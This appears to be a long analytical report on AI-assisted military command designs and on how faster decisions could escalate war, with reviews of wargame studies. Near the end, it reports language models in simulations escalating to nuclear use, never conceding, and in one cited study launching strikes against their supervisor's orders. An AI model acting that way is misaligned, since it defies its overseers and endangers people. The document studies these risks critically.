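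Software could keep the captain's video off the general's screen unless the captain sends it up. This restriction would be hard to maintain, because a general or minister who has to answer for a mistake will want to spot it in advance.

### The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control

The US Army is building a shared picture of this kind, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). It replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one body of data that every level from soldier to corps can use. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tested the prototype, describes four layers: the radios, the infrastructure that brings the feeds together, the data, and the applications that soldiers see. In June 2026 the Army put the defence company Anduril in charge of the common data layer, working with Palantir and Raft, according to DVIDS, the US military's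 media service.

The division ran five exercises called Ivy Sting, roughly one every two months from September 2025. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) reported that the fourth included work on overcoming jammers. The U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* describes a larger exercise in May with two brigades. In July, about 8,900 people took part in the final test at Fort Irwin, California, against what Ellis called a dedicated opposing force. The Army then announced that NGC2 was ready to spread to other units, beginning with I Corps headquarters.

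AFCEA's *The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control Is 'Ready,' Leader Says* reports results that Ellis gave in August. The division processed each target in under four minutes, which is a measure of latency, and one leader saw a 60% increase in the volume of fire, which is a measure of throughput. (AFCEA takes this leader to be someone using NGC2, but Ellis spoke of fire "coming at him", which sounds more like a commander on the opposing side.) Ellis didn't say how long processing took before, or how much of the extra fire hit useful targets. He credits better targeting and use of data, but his division had also spent ten months rehearsing. He is well informed but hardly independent, though he does say that the system is "ready, but not done".

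The Army has become more modest about what NGC2 will change. In October 2025, Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian told Breaking Defense (2025) that it was expected to "entirely change the way the Army is going to fight". By July 2026, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry said that technology speeds up decisions "but does not change how we fight" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). If McCurry is right, the Army is making its existing chain of command faster without changing its structure.

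It's unclear whether NGC2 moves decisions up or down the chain of command. Company commanders carried its devices at Fort Irwin, which should help them act alone. But Ellis also thought it was effective for the division headquarters to enable the flow of fire, which sounds more centralised. The four-minute and 60% figures don't measure where decisions are made, but the Army could find out by counting how often a senior headquarters queried or overrode a junior one, with and without the system.

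### Mission command supported by AI

Prussian officers developed mission command in the 19th century, partly because armies had become too spread out and too fast for one general to control. If that was the reason, better communications might make it unnecessary, and in 1996 one American writer predicted that digital technology would end it. But jamming can quickly cut a general off from distant units, and even with perfect links, one general can't think properly about 200 units at once.

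NATO defines mission command as "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". An article in The Defence Horizon Journal argues that people often read this too loosely, as delegating only execution, which even the Russian army does. On a stricter reading, the superior decides only the purpose and the subordinate chooses the action.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, explain how AI could support this. They want a great deal of data to go up the chain of command and short, selected guidance to come down. They cite research in which people's decisions improved with more information up to a point, then got worse. AI would first organise the raw data ("condensation") and then cut it down to what each person needs ("distillation").

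In one imagined scenario, a Ukrainian captain east of Bakhmut sees a single important alert about an armoured column stopped three kilometres away. He requests a strike, which arrives moments later. Meanwhile, analysts at headquarters infer from vehicles massing in ravines that the enemy is probably preparing a flank attack.

The captain's screen is uncluttered because software has left most things out, so he may be in Talbert's triage trap. The omission could also matter to his superiors. If headquarters would rather watch the column for another hour to learn where the attack is coming from, the most useful message it could send the captain is a reason to leave the column alone. Software that selects information for strikes may leave that message out as irrelevant. Matei and Reed offer a framework and ways to measure it, but no trial comparing captains who saw only the selected information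 with captains who saw all of it.

Mission command works well when communications fail, since subordinates already know what their superior wants. But their knowledge can go out of date, like any approval given in advance. This problem predates AI. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent. Faster targeting would let a unit in this position do more damage before the news arrived.

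### Command by negation

Navies use command by negation, an arrangement between approving every action and leaving subordinates alone. During the Cold War, the US Navy expected Soviet missiles to arrive too quickly for one admiral to manage the defence of a whole group of ships, so it gave air defence, submarine hunting and surface combat to separate commanders. Each commander acts on an agreed plan and reports his intentions to the admiral, often in a message that begins "unless otherwise directed". The admiral intervenes only to stop or change an action.

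Under command by negation, subordinates' proposed actions go ahead unless a superior objects. Suppose ten subordinates each propose six actions an hour, and their superior has time to consider 20 of the 60. The other 40 would wait if every action needed approval, but under command by negation they go ahead without senior review. Command by negation is the better choice when a delay would usually do more harm than a mistake, as is normally the case when missiles are approaching a ship.

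At level 6 on Sheridan's scale, a machine acts unless a person vetoes it in time. This is command by negation with a machine as the subordinate. The naval version works partly because the subordinate is an experienced officer who knows the admiral. If an airliner strays into the area, the officer can guess that the admiral would want to hear about it first, whereas software requests approval only in circumstances its programmers anticipated.

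Broken communications are more dangerous here than under a system of approval, because a subordinate can't tell whether silence means the superior has no objection or the link has failed. A force could reduce this risk by requiring a regular signal from above and letting the subordinate's authority lapse if it stops. That would be sensible for attacks on an enemy's territory, but it could be fatal for a ship defending itself, since an enemy could switch off the ship's defences by jamming the signal.

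### The mosaic proposal

Clark and colleagues assume that commanders will often lose contact with their forces. They would replace some large units with a greater number of small ones, so that each loss would matter less and an enemy would find the force harder to understand. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed boats could replace a group of three destroyers. Clark and colleagues propose human command with machine control because people couldn't manage so many units by hand.

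A commander first enters the tasks, their priorities, the acceptable risk and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The software identifies the units it can reach, and the commander chooses which of them to make available. These units "bid" for tasks, much as a ride-sharing app assigns a passenger to the nearest driver with a suitable car. The software combines the best bids into several plans. The commander picks one, or changes the tasks and runs the software again.

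In the mosaic proposal, commanders control whichever units they can communicate with, whereas most forces choose a chain of command and then try to keep everyone connected to it. If jamming cuts a force in two, software divides it into cells, each with its own commander, keeps related tasks in the same cell, and estimates what the other cells are doing until contact returns. Clark and colleagues think ordinary mission command would fail in this situation because a junior officer who suddenly has to direct drones and missiles without a planning staff may make bad decisions or fall back on habits that an enemy can predict.

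Of the five designs, this one addresses lost communications in the most detail, but it makes strategic control harder. Every cell needs an up-to-date copy of the government's limits, but cells that have lost contact won't get updates. Two cells might also carry out strikes that each look modest but together look like a major offensive. Clark and colleagues warn that an adversary may see a scattered, confusing force as a prelude to attack and strike first. They would therefore keep some traditional units visible, because allies and enemies know how to interpret them.

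Three wargames set around 2035 tested the idea. In the hardest game, American forces had to weaken a network of enemy radars and missiles in Kenya and Tanzania. One team commanded a traditional force and planned by hand, while three cells shared a mosaic force of about the same total capability and used a simple version of the control software.

The mosaic cells planned faster and ran more operations at once, and only they achieved the objective in the hardest game. They lost more units than the traditional team, but most were small or uncrewed, so their total losses cost less than a third as much. The traditional team took so long over its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth.

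Clark and colleagues acknowledge limits to what the games prove. The enemy followed a script, so the games couldn't show whether the mosaic force would confuse a real opponent. The mosaic side had more players in total, which may explain why it planned more operations. The organisers also assumed that engineers had solved the communications, logistics and control software problems that are the main reasons to doubt the design would work.

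The games are weakest as evidence about judgement. They were partly meant to test whether commanders could come to trust the software's plans, and the players did accept most of them. But the software couldn't explain its plans in detail, and players who disliked every plan weren't allowed to write their own. Players also paid a lot of attention to a single score attached to each plan, though the score wasn't a true measure of what the force could do. The acceptance that Clark and colleagues count as trust could just as well be automation bias.

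Another result supports using mission command even without AI. The gap in the number of operations narrowed in the third game, largely because returning players on the traditional team let their subordinate units work out more of the tactics. This didn't last, because heavy losses later forced the team back into detailed planning. Clark and colleagues also accept that the traditional team might have planned faster with better software. To separate these effects, organisers would need four teams of equal size, with each kind of force given to one team with the software and one without it.

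### Headquarters staffed partly by AI agents

Other reformers would keep the fighting units as they are and shrink the headquarters. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025), which summarises work by the political scientist Benjamin Jensen, observes that Napoleon would recognise a modern military staff. Headquarters have added people for air, space and information, and coordinating them has become a problem in itself. If every section must agree with every other, six sections have 15 pairs to reconcile and twelve have 66.

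Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, propose handing much of this work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of tasks towards a goal. The agents would combine intelligence, refine threat assessments and recommend actions, cutting some decisions from days to minutes. They compare three kinds of staff, Networked, Relational and Adaptive, and judge the Adaptive staff, in which officers and agents keep revising the plan together, the most effective and resilient. The Pentagon's AI office supported the research, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, a company that sells such agents to the military, so independent tests would be valuable.

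*The Machine Staff*, the commentary in War on the Rocks that drew on the Nellis experiments, is more specific about whom to remove. It proposes cutting the staff who produce information, for example by assembling briefings, and mostly keeping those who coordinate it and are accountable for the result. It suggests starting with the running estimate, each section's continually updated assessment of its own area. A smaller headquarters would also emit fewer radio signals and be easier to hide, which may help it avoid a missile strike.

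Both proposals could leave a headquarters with too few people when communications fail. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect people to take over from the agents, but the reform will have removed many of those people. Suppose a headquarters shrinks from 100 people to 20, and software does the work of the other 80. If the software stops, each person has five times as much to do, possibly with skills they haven't used for a year. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* suggests narrower tools on local computers and clear fallback modes for headquarters with poor links. This should help, but narrower tools do less of the work, so such a headquarters would need more people than one with good links.

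The War on the Rocks commentary acknowledges both risks and adds that an enemy could mislead a small staff by feeding decoys and false signals to the software. It proposes piloting the design in one headquarters first. The pilot would be most informative if the organisers cut the network without warning and compared the results with those of a full-sized staff.

Strategic command might also lose expertise. Ministers depend on staff officers to tell them when a plan is legal and feasible but a bad idea. These officers often learn enough to object by doing the dull work of assembling the plan. If staff only review finished options, fewer of them will have that knowledge, even if the reform keeps all the senior posts.

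### The Army War College wargames

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) provides some evidence on how staffs use these tools. It describes two instructional games at the US Army War College in July 2025 that included Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network.

In a game about the Pacific on 18 July, the organisers discouraged one team from using the AI at the start. As soon as the rules permitted, the players asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, which the players noticed about 30 minutes into the game. One of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the plan anchored the team, meaning that the players kept reasoning from it even after they found the flaw. They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

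In the other game, on 1 July, Army strategists in training had to recommend a policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's initial one, but neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed the omission because earlier classes had discussed Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can only extend patterns in its data and can't come up with a consideration nobody has mentioned.

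The Taiwan case doesn't establish this, because one omission by a model that is now well out of date can't show what all such systems are unable to do by design. The students also missed Taiwan, so people showed no advantage over the AI, apart from one experienced facilitator who had seen the exercise before. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and they don't report how teams without the AI performed.

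The anchoring case is more persuasive because it fits other findings on automation bias. It also makes the mosaic results look less reassuring. Players in those games accepted the software's plans quickly, but they faced no live enemy who could exploit a bad one. When a plan was faulty at the War College, quick acceptance nearly lost the game.

Wilcox and Metcalf accept that AI can help with the technical side of control, such as managing information, but they object to replacing the commander's judgement and see mission command as the better basis for reform. Their most practical advice is for planners to think about a problem before asking the software, and to stop using the software when they no longer understand their own plan. This would take some of the time the software saves, but perhaps not much, since a team that had spent ten minutes listing its resources might have spotted the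 flaw at once.

### Two-speed command

Two-speed command combines ideas that several writers hold separately. Automated systems shoot down incoming missiles within limits that people set in advance, while senior people review strikes with possible strategic consequences more slowly. White's action thresholds suit the fast part, and Talbert's deliberate friction suits the slow part. Scale AI, a vendor, makes a similar division. It thinks machines can soon do more to support planning, logistics and battle management, but that politically sensitive or "strategically escalatory" functions need more human judgement.

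This design handles failed communications well because it can set a different default for each kind of decision. A ship that loses contact continues to defend itself, as under command by negation, while a bomber crew that loses contact before a strike on the enemy's capital does not attack without approval. The enemy will work this out and may jam communications to delay the strikes, so the slow part needs reliable backup links.

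The hard part is sorting out which strikes need slow review. Suppose a force hits 340 targets a day, as US forces averaged in Iran, and sends 5% of them for slow review. One senior team working in shifts could review those 17 a day at an hour each. Suppose too, as before, that one target in 5,000 has serious political consequences. If the sorting picks out 80% of these targets and the review stops them all, the force would hit one about every ten weeks instead of every two. This is a large improvement for little extra work, but it depends on the sorting catching 80% of them, and the school in Minab would not have looked sensitive to anyone who believed the database.

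Ministers can improve the sorting by basing it on facts that staff can check without understanding the target. They might require slow review for fixed sites whose records nobody has verified in the past year, strikes inside a capital, and targets connected to nuclear forces. They could also change this list as a war develops, for instance by adding all strikes near a border during ceasefire talks.

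Defensive decisions don't always belong in the fast, automated part of a command structure. The crew of USS Vincennes believed they were defending their ship when they shot down an airliner, causing an international crisis. A more cautious version would automate fire only against missiles and drones, and require a person to decide whether to fire on anything that might have people on board. Crews would have less protection against enemy aircraft, so governments might reasonably relax this rule in a full-scale war.

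### Midnight Hammer and Epic Fury

Two American operations against Iran allow a rough comparison of command structures. In the first, Operation Midnight Hammer, on the night of 21 June 2025, seven B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to Iran while others flew over the Pacific as decoys. In about 25 minutes, the US force dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired Tomahawk missiles at Isfahan. The second, Operation Epic Fury, began eight months later.

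In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, the guest contributor Burak Oktenli argues that NATO should copy the command structure of Operation Midnight Hammer. Planners and engineers had spent several years deciding whether to attack Fordow, which weapon to use and how many to drop, with time to test their answers, and they left none of these decisions to the pilot. In Operation Epic Fury, he argues, commanders improvised authority at machine speed, and the faster targeting cycle removed the time in which somebody would have checked the record for the school in Minab.

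Oktenli concedes that a few nuclear sites, which analysts had watched for years, are easier to strike accurately than a long list of targets, and that nobody can script most combat. He also points out that the crews in Midnight Hammer were following a script, so the operation wasn't strictly a case of pre-delegated authority, in which a commander on the spot may choose to act within set rules. The operation is therefore closest to traditional centralised planning and provides little evidence about designs that let subordinates or machines decide.

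The absence of mistakes in Midnight Hammer is also weak evidence, because the operation targeted only three sites. A command system that makes a disastrous error at two targets in every 1,000 would make none at three sites more than 99% of the time. Even a system that went wrong at one site in ten would have a 73% chance of making no errors. Epic Fury had more than 1,000 targets on its first day, so errors were much more likely whichever command structure the Americans used.

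The larger problem is that, according to General Caine, the first day of Epic Fury was planned in advance. The school was a planned target, as Fordow was in Midnight Hammer, but Midnight Hammer's planners had studied their few sites closely. Advance planning allows time for checks but doesn't ensure that anyone does them. CNN reported that commanders ignored warnings about unverified records. If that is right, it would also contradict Oktenli's claim that the question never arose.

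Midnight Hammer had mixed strategic results. Leaders had unusually good control because the bombers' long flight gave the president hours to recall them, and the operation ended when the bombers left. But it didn't settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States and Iran were at war again within the year.

These objections don't refute Oktenli's narrower argument that every operation, whatever its tempo, should include a point that others can inspect, where someone with authority approves the use of force and confirms that the data is current. The Minab case supports this whether the school was added to the target list quickly or slowly. Any of the five designs could include such a point, although it would be awkward for a mosaic force whose software keeps forming new groups of units.

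In coalition operations, a national commander can traditionally play a "red card", refusing to take part in a strike that breaks that country's rules. Oktenli worries that a decision cycle of seconds would leave no time to play it. This could well happen with a mobile launcher, so allies may have to agree in advance on the kinds of target they accept. Fixed sites don't require such speed, so a British or German officer could examine the first day's target list weeks before a war, if the Americans were willing to share it.

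## How could faster decisions escalate a war?

Governments can escalate a war on purpose or without meaning to. Escalation is accidental when it starts with something nobody intended, such as a software fault that fires a weapon. It is inadvertent when one side acts as it meant to, but the other finds the act far more threatening than intended. For example, an air force might destroy a radar to protect a convoy without realising that the radar also gives warning of a nuclear attack.

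Speed could contribute to unwanted escalation in four main ways. Automated systems might react to each other, leaders might run out of time to exchange signals, the faster side might gain too much by striking first, and attacks on command networks might leave nobody able to stop the fighting.

### Machines that react to each other

Suppose two navies with automated defences face each other in a strait. A sensor on one ship mistakes a drone for a missile, and the ship shoots it down. The other navy's software treats the shot as an attack and fires at the ship from the coast. The ship's software then fires at the launcher, which is on the other country's soil, while both captains are still reading the first alert. White calls this kind of exchange an "algorithmic flash war". In his version, a sensor fault or a planted false signal causes one side's predict-act software to strike, which triggers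 the other side's software.

Whether the exchange grows depends on how strongly each side replies. If one side answers with *a* times the force used against it and the other with *b* times, each round trip multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. If both multipliers are 1.2, the force grows by 44% per round trip and reaches about 240 times its starting level after 15 round trips. If one side lowers its multiplier to 0.6, the product falls to 0.72 and the exchange dies out.

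The speed of replies determines how long people have to intervene, though it doesn't appear in this formula. Fifteen round trips take a month if each reply takes a day, but one minute if each takes two seconds. Automation can remove the chance to stop a growing exchange, even if it doesn't make either side reply more forcefully.

The best place to break this chain is between defending and hitting back. If the software may only shoot down objects flying towards the ship, a person has to decide whether to attack the launcher. One navy can adopt this rule without the other's agreement, because only the product of the two sides' multipliers has to stay below one. But that navy must then respond with less force than it received, which is hard for a government to justify after one of its ships has been hit.

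### The flash-crash comparison

White compares this danger with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost roughly a trillion dollars within minutes. He blames competing high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second. Regulators who investigated put more weight on one investment fund, whose automated program sold a very large number of futures into an already volatile market. High-frequency programs bought some of these futures, then resold them, which helped drive the price down. In both accounts, each program was doing something reasonable for its owner, but together they produced a result the owners hadn't wanted.

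The crash was also brief, for reasons that wouldn't apply in a war. An automatic circuit breaker at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about 20 minutes. The exchanges then cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. The regulators had authority over the whole market and soon introduced pauses for individual shares.

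A stock exchange can pause trading for everyone and cancel trades afterwards, but no regulator can make two countries at war stop for five seconds, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Bargain hunters push a share price back up when it falls too far, whereas a country that has lost a ship may want to sink one in return.

But most fighting is much slower than trading. A trading program needs only a network connection, while a missile battery has to be within range and its missile may take minutes to arrive. The comparison works best for cyberattacks, jamming and short-range defences, where software can act almost at once, and is less convincing for a tank division.

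Rivals could promise to install circuit breakers in their military software, but each would struggle to check that the other had done so. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors once used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They point out that inspectors have no comparable way to detect dangerous behaviour in AI before it happens. Governments may therefore have to rely on circuit breakers in their own systems, and the multipliers show why these can still help.

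### Less time for signals

A government that wants to keep a war limited has to make this clear to its opponent. It might do so by pausing its bombing. The opponent then has to notice the pause, debate what it means and reply. Suppose this takes 12 hours, but the attacker pauses for only six. The attacker's software already has the next targets ready, so the strikes resume before an answer arrives. The opponent concludes that the attacker paused only to rearm, and retaliates.

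The attacker can break this chain by basing the length of the pause on how quickly the opponent can decide, and by saying publicly what the pause is for. The opponent can use the pause to move its launchers, but an attacker that can quickly find them again loses less by waiting, so fast targeting could make restraint easier.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, support using language models in national security but accept that speed can be a weakness in a crisis. Leaders often have to imagine the opponent's position or slow things down until people are calmer.

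Machines also make signals harder to interpret. In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame on "thinking machines" in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. It concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A captain may turn his ship away to ease tensions, but software that looks for threats may record only a change of course. When both sides automate, people have to understand the opponent's machines as well as its leaders, and the machines have to interpret both people and each other.

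RAND also warns that uncrewed systems could make it harder to reassure allies. Troops on an ally's soil show commitment partly because an attack would kill them, and a squadron of drones doesn't show the same commitment. The wargame can show only that this kind of escalation from faster decisions is plausible, not how often it would happen, because a game's designers decide how its imaginary machines behave.

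Leaders can also misjudge the signals they send. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that commanders may assess a strike using the same data systems that recommended it, and so infer results that nobody has observed. For example, a commander might believe a strike looked limited to the opponent because his software classified it as limited, even though it had killed the opponent's officials. Annett and Giordano offer an argument rather than data, but the remedy is fairly easy. Before the next wave of strikes, someone who doesn't use the targeting system should ask how the last wave looked to the opponent.

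### A stronger reason to strike first

If fast targeting lets an attacker destroy most of an opponent's missiles before they can launch, both sides have reason to fear that the other will strike first. Suppose a government expects to lose *F* if it starts a war, *S* if the opponent starts it, and nothing if there is no war. If it thinks the opponent will attack with probability *q*, striking first has the lower expected loss when *F* < *q* × *S*, that is, when *q* > *F* / *S*.

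| Situation | Loss if it strikes first (*F*) | Loss if the opponent does (*S*) | Probability of attack that justifies striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow targeting | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Fast targeting, vulnerable forces | 30 | 150 | 20% |
| Fast targeting, forces that can survive | 60 | 75 | 80% |

These losses are made up, but they show how faster targeting can lead a government to attack on much weaker suspicion. The opponent can do the same calculation. Each side then has more reason to expect an attack, which raises *q* and makes striking first look even better. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

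Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that an expert group convened by RAND worried that faster analysis of intelligence could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable. Those countries might then take drastic steps even if nobody was planning to attack them.

Making forces harder to destroy breaks this chain, as the third row of the table shows. A government can hide missiles, spread them out or put them on submarines, so that an opponent gains little by striking first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, known as second-strike capability.

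AI might also help to find the hidden missiles, though the war in Iran suggests that this is difficult. US intelligence assessed that about 70% of Iran's mobile launchers survived a campaign against more than 13,000 targets. But a government with only 20 nuclear missiles may still worry if it expects only 70% of them to survive.

### When nobody can order a halt

An attacker with fast targeting can hit headquarters, radio masts and data centres across a country in a few hours. This may disorganise the defence, but it may also cut the country's leaders off from their forces. Units that lose contact carry on under their last orders. If the leaders then agree to a ceasefire, some units won't hear about it. When those units keep firing, the attacker may take it as a sign of bad faith and resume bombing.

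Suppose a government has 50 missile units, and a ceasefire order has a 95% chance of reaching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it reaches all 50 is only about 8%, so at least one unit will probably miss the order even if the leaders sincerely want a ceasefire. For a 95% chance of reaching every unit, the order would need about a 99.9% chance of reaching each one.

In an article for CSIS, Johnson describes a related problem. Jamming and cyberattacks can cut off junior officers and leave them to decide for themselves what to do. Under pressure to act quickly, they may change their software's settings or launch countermeasures that conflict with political leaders' aims. He mentions that in 2009 Shiite militia fighters used off-the-shelf software to tap into unsecured video from American Predator drones. That case shows how exposed military communications can be, but it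 didn't lead to the escalation he fears, so this part of his argument is still mostly theory.

The attacker can break the chain by sparing the communication links that the opponent's leaders would need to stop the war. This weakens the attacker's military position, because the opponent can also use those links to order attacks. A smaller military sacrifice is to allow a period after any ceasefire, perhaps two days, in which isolated shots don't count as a violation. The defender can help by setting an expiry time on its orders to any units it doesn't need for its own protection.

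Chinese theorists treat command networks as a main target, and the United States opened its war with Iran by killing the supreme leader. Planners on either side have reason to ask who would be left to accept terms after such attacks, and whether the missile crews would obey them.

### Language models in charge of countries

Researchers have also tested escalation by letting language models run imaginary countries. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues created eight nations with partly conflicting goals and had the same model play all eight for 14 turns, each representing a day. The models could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

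The researchers scored each action for escalation, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and added up each nation's daily score. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In the neutral scenario, where no nation had attacked another, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and nuclear attacks made up 0.2% of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, did so in about 7% of its actions, once giving its reasoning as "We have it! Let's use it."

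The average scores are a poor guide to which model was most dangerous. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 took no violent actions but scored 9.78, while Llama-2-Chat took some violent actions and a few nuclear ones but averaged 4.44. This is partly because scores are summed over actions, and the reported percentages imply that GPT-4 took about three times as many actions as Llama-2-Chat. The study also provides little evidence about speed, because every model had one turn a day and the pace never varied.

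Elbaum and Panter used the neutral scenario from the same game to test ways of reducing escalation. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They ran each version ten times.

| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less random output (temperature cut from 1 to 0.5) | 3.96 | 38% |
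| Almost no randomness (temperature 0.01) | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of an unwanted response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear attacks disappeared. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a short instruction can make a large difference, so a simulation without one may exaggerate the risk from a model that a careful staff has set up. But they tested only one model, and their game didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a country that gave up everything it wanted would have scored very well.

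More capable models haven't clearly solved the problem. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. Better reasoning didn't remove the risk in those tests, and models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. In each turn, each model predicted its opponent's move, announced its own planned move and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice until both had committed.

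At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks where Payne could see what happened next.

The rules help to explain this. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but whether a game ended depended on territory, surrender, all-out nuclear war and the turn limit, not on how many people were killed. A model may have escalated simply because doing so helped it win. Payne sees the results as a sign that the taboo against nuclear weapons does little to restrain the models, but the game is a weak test of this because it rewards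 breaking the taboo.

Deadlines had the most striking effect. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games that had no deadline and won six of the eight that had one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack) with one. A model that looks safe in a long, open-ended test may therefore behave differently when it is about to lose.

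These deadlines fixed the turn on which the game ended, but didn't reduce the time a model had to think. The result is therefore more relevant to the incentive to strike before an opportunity closes than to hurried judgement. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the result.

Payne also built in accidents, giving each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming more extreme than the model had chosen. Only the model that suffered the accident was told about it. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser nuclear option that an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini once chose all-out war deliberately. The accidents are artificial, but they show why a force operating one step below catastrophe has little room for error.

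### What the simulations say about advisers

Having a model play a president is a poor way to test how software would advise one. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to the adviser's role by asking eight models to recommend one of several listed options. They wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crisis escalation, and varied the country and the wording. They ran each prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

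In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model recommended actual use in less than 2% of answers. Payne's 95% is much higher partly because it is a share of games, each with about 31 choices. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of such games would include it. Payne's rules probably explain much of the remaining gap. Neither study's percentages are estimates of what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

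The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% some runs recommended a nuclear option while others didn't. A staff officer who asks a model once won't see this variation. Reducing the randomness would make the advice more consistent but not necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of answers.

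The country mattered more than alarming wording. Nuclear options averaged 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States, while sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike added at most eight percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect their real nuclear policies. The language models reason in can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave models the same history of nine rounds of escalation and changed only the language. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

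To see what these results can say about human leaders, suppose a leader would choose a nuclear threat with probability *h* without advice, and the model would recommend one with probability *m*. If the leader adopts the model's choice a fraction *w* of the time and otherwise decides alone, the probability of a threat is

(1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *m*.

If *h* is 2%, *m* is 20% and *w* is 25%, the advice raises the probability of a threat from 2% to 6.5%. Under the same formula, the advice makes a threat less likely if the leader is more aggressive than the model.

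The simulations measure *m*, but only for particular prompts and for models that newer ones have since replaced. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, so they can't estimate *h*, though they cite a US–China wargame in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. As for *w*, experiments on automation bias suggest that people sometimes defer to software, but identifying an aircraft from its wings is very different from deciding whether to threaten a nuclear strike.

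The formula also leaves out how advice can change what leaders consider. An adviser might never mention a ceasefire, or might suggest an option nobody had thought of. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. A better test would randomly assign an AI adviser to some teams of officials and not others, put all the teams through the same crisis, and vary how long they had to decide.

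### Could speed calm a crisis?

Early and accurate information can prevent a war that would otherwise start from a misunderstanding. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its neighbour's military exercise is cover for an attack. The government's sensors would detect preparations in nine real attacks out of ten, but would also raise a false alarm in one harmless exercise out of ten. If they raise no alarm, the probability of an attack falls from 30% to less than 5%. If they raise one, it rises to 79%.

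Whether these sensors make war less likely depends on how vulnerable the government feels. With the 20% threshold from the earlier table, it would have attacked on suspicion alone, but with the sensors it would hold back in nine out of ten harmless exercises. With the 60% threshold, it would have waited without the sensors, but a false alarm from them would lead it to attack a neighbour that had planned nothing. With the 80% threshold, it would wait with or without the sensors. Better information therefore helps a nervous government most, and a government whose forces can survive an attack is the least likely to start a war because of a sensor error.

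Speed can also discourage surprise attacks by helping the defender. If a country can spot preparations and move its launchers within minutes, an attacker will expect to destroy fewer of them and has less reason to try. But better sensors may also help the attacker track the launchers, and which side gains more depends on geography and how well each can hide. Spending on warning, shelters and missile defence is more likely to reduce tensions than spending on faster strikes, although a country that feels protected by its missile defences may also become bolder.

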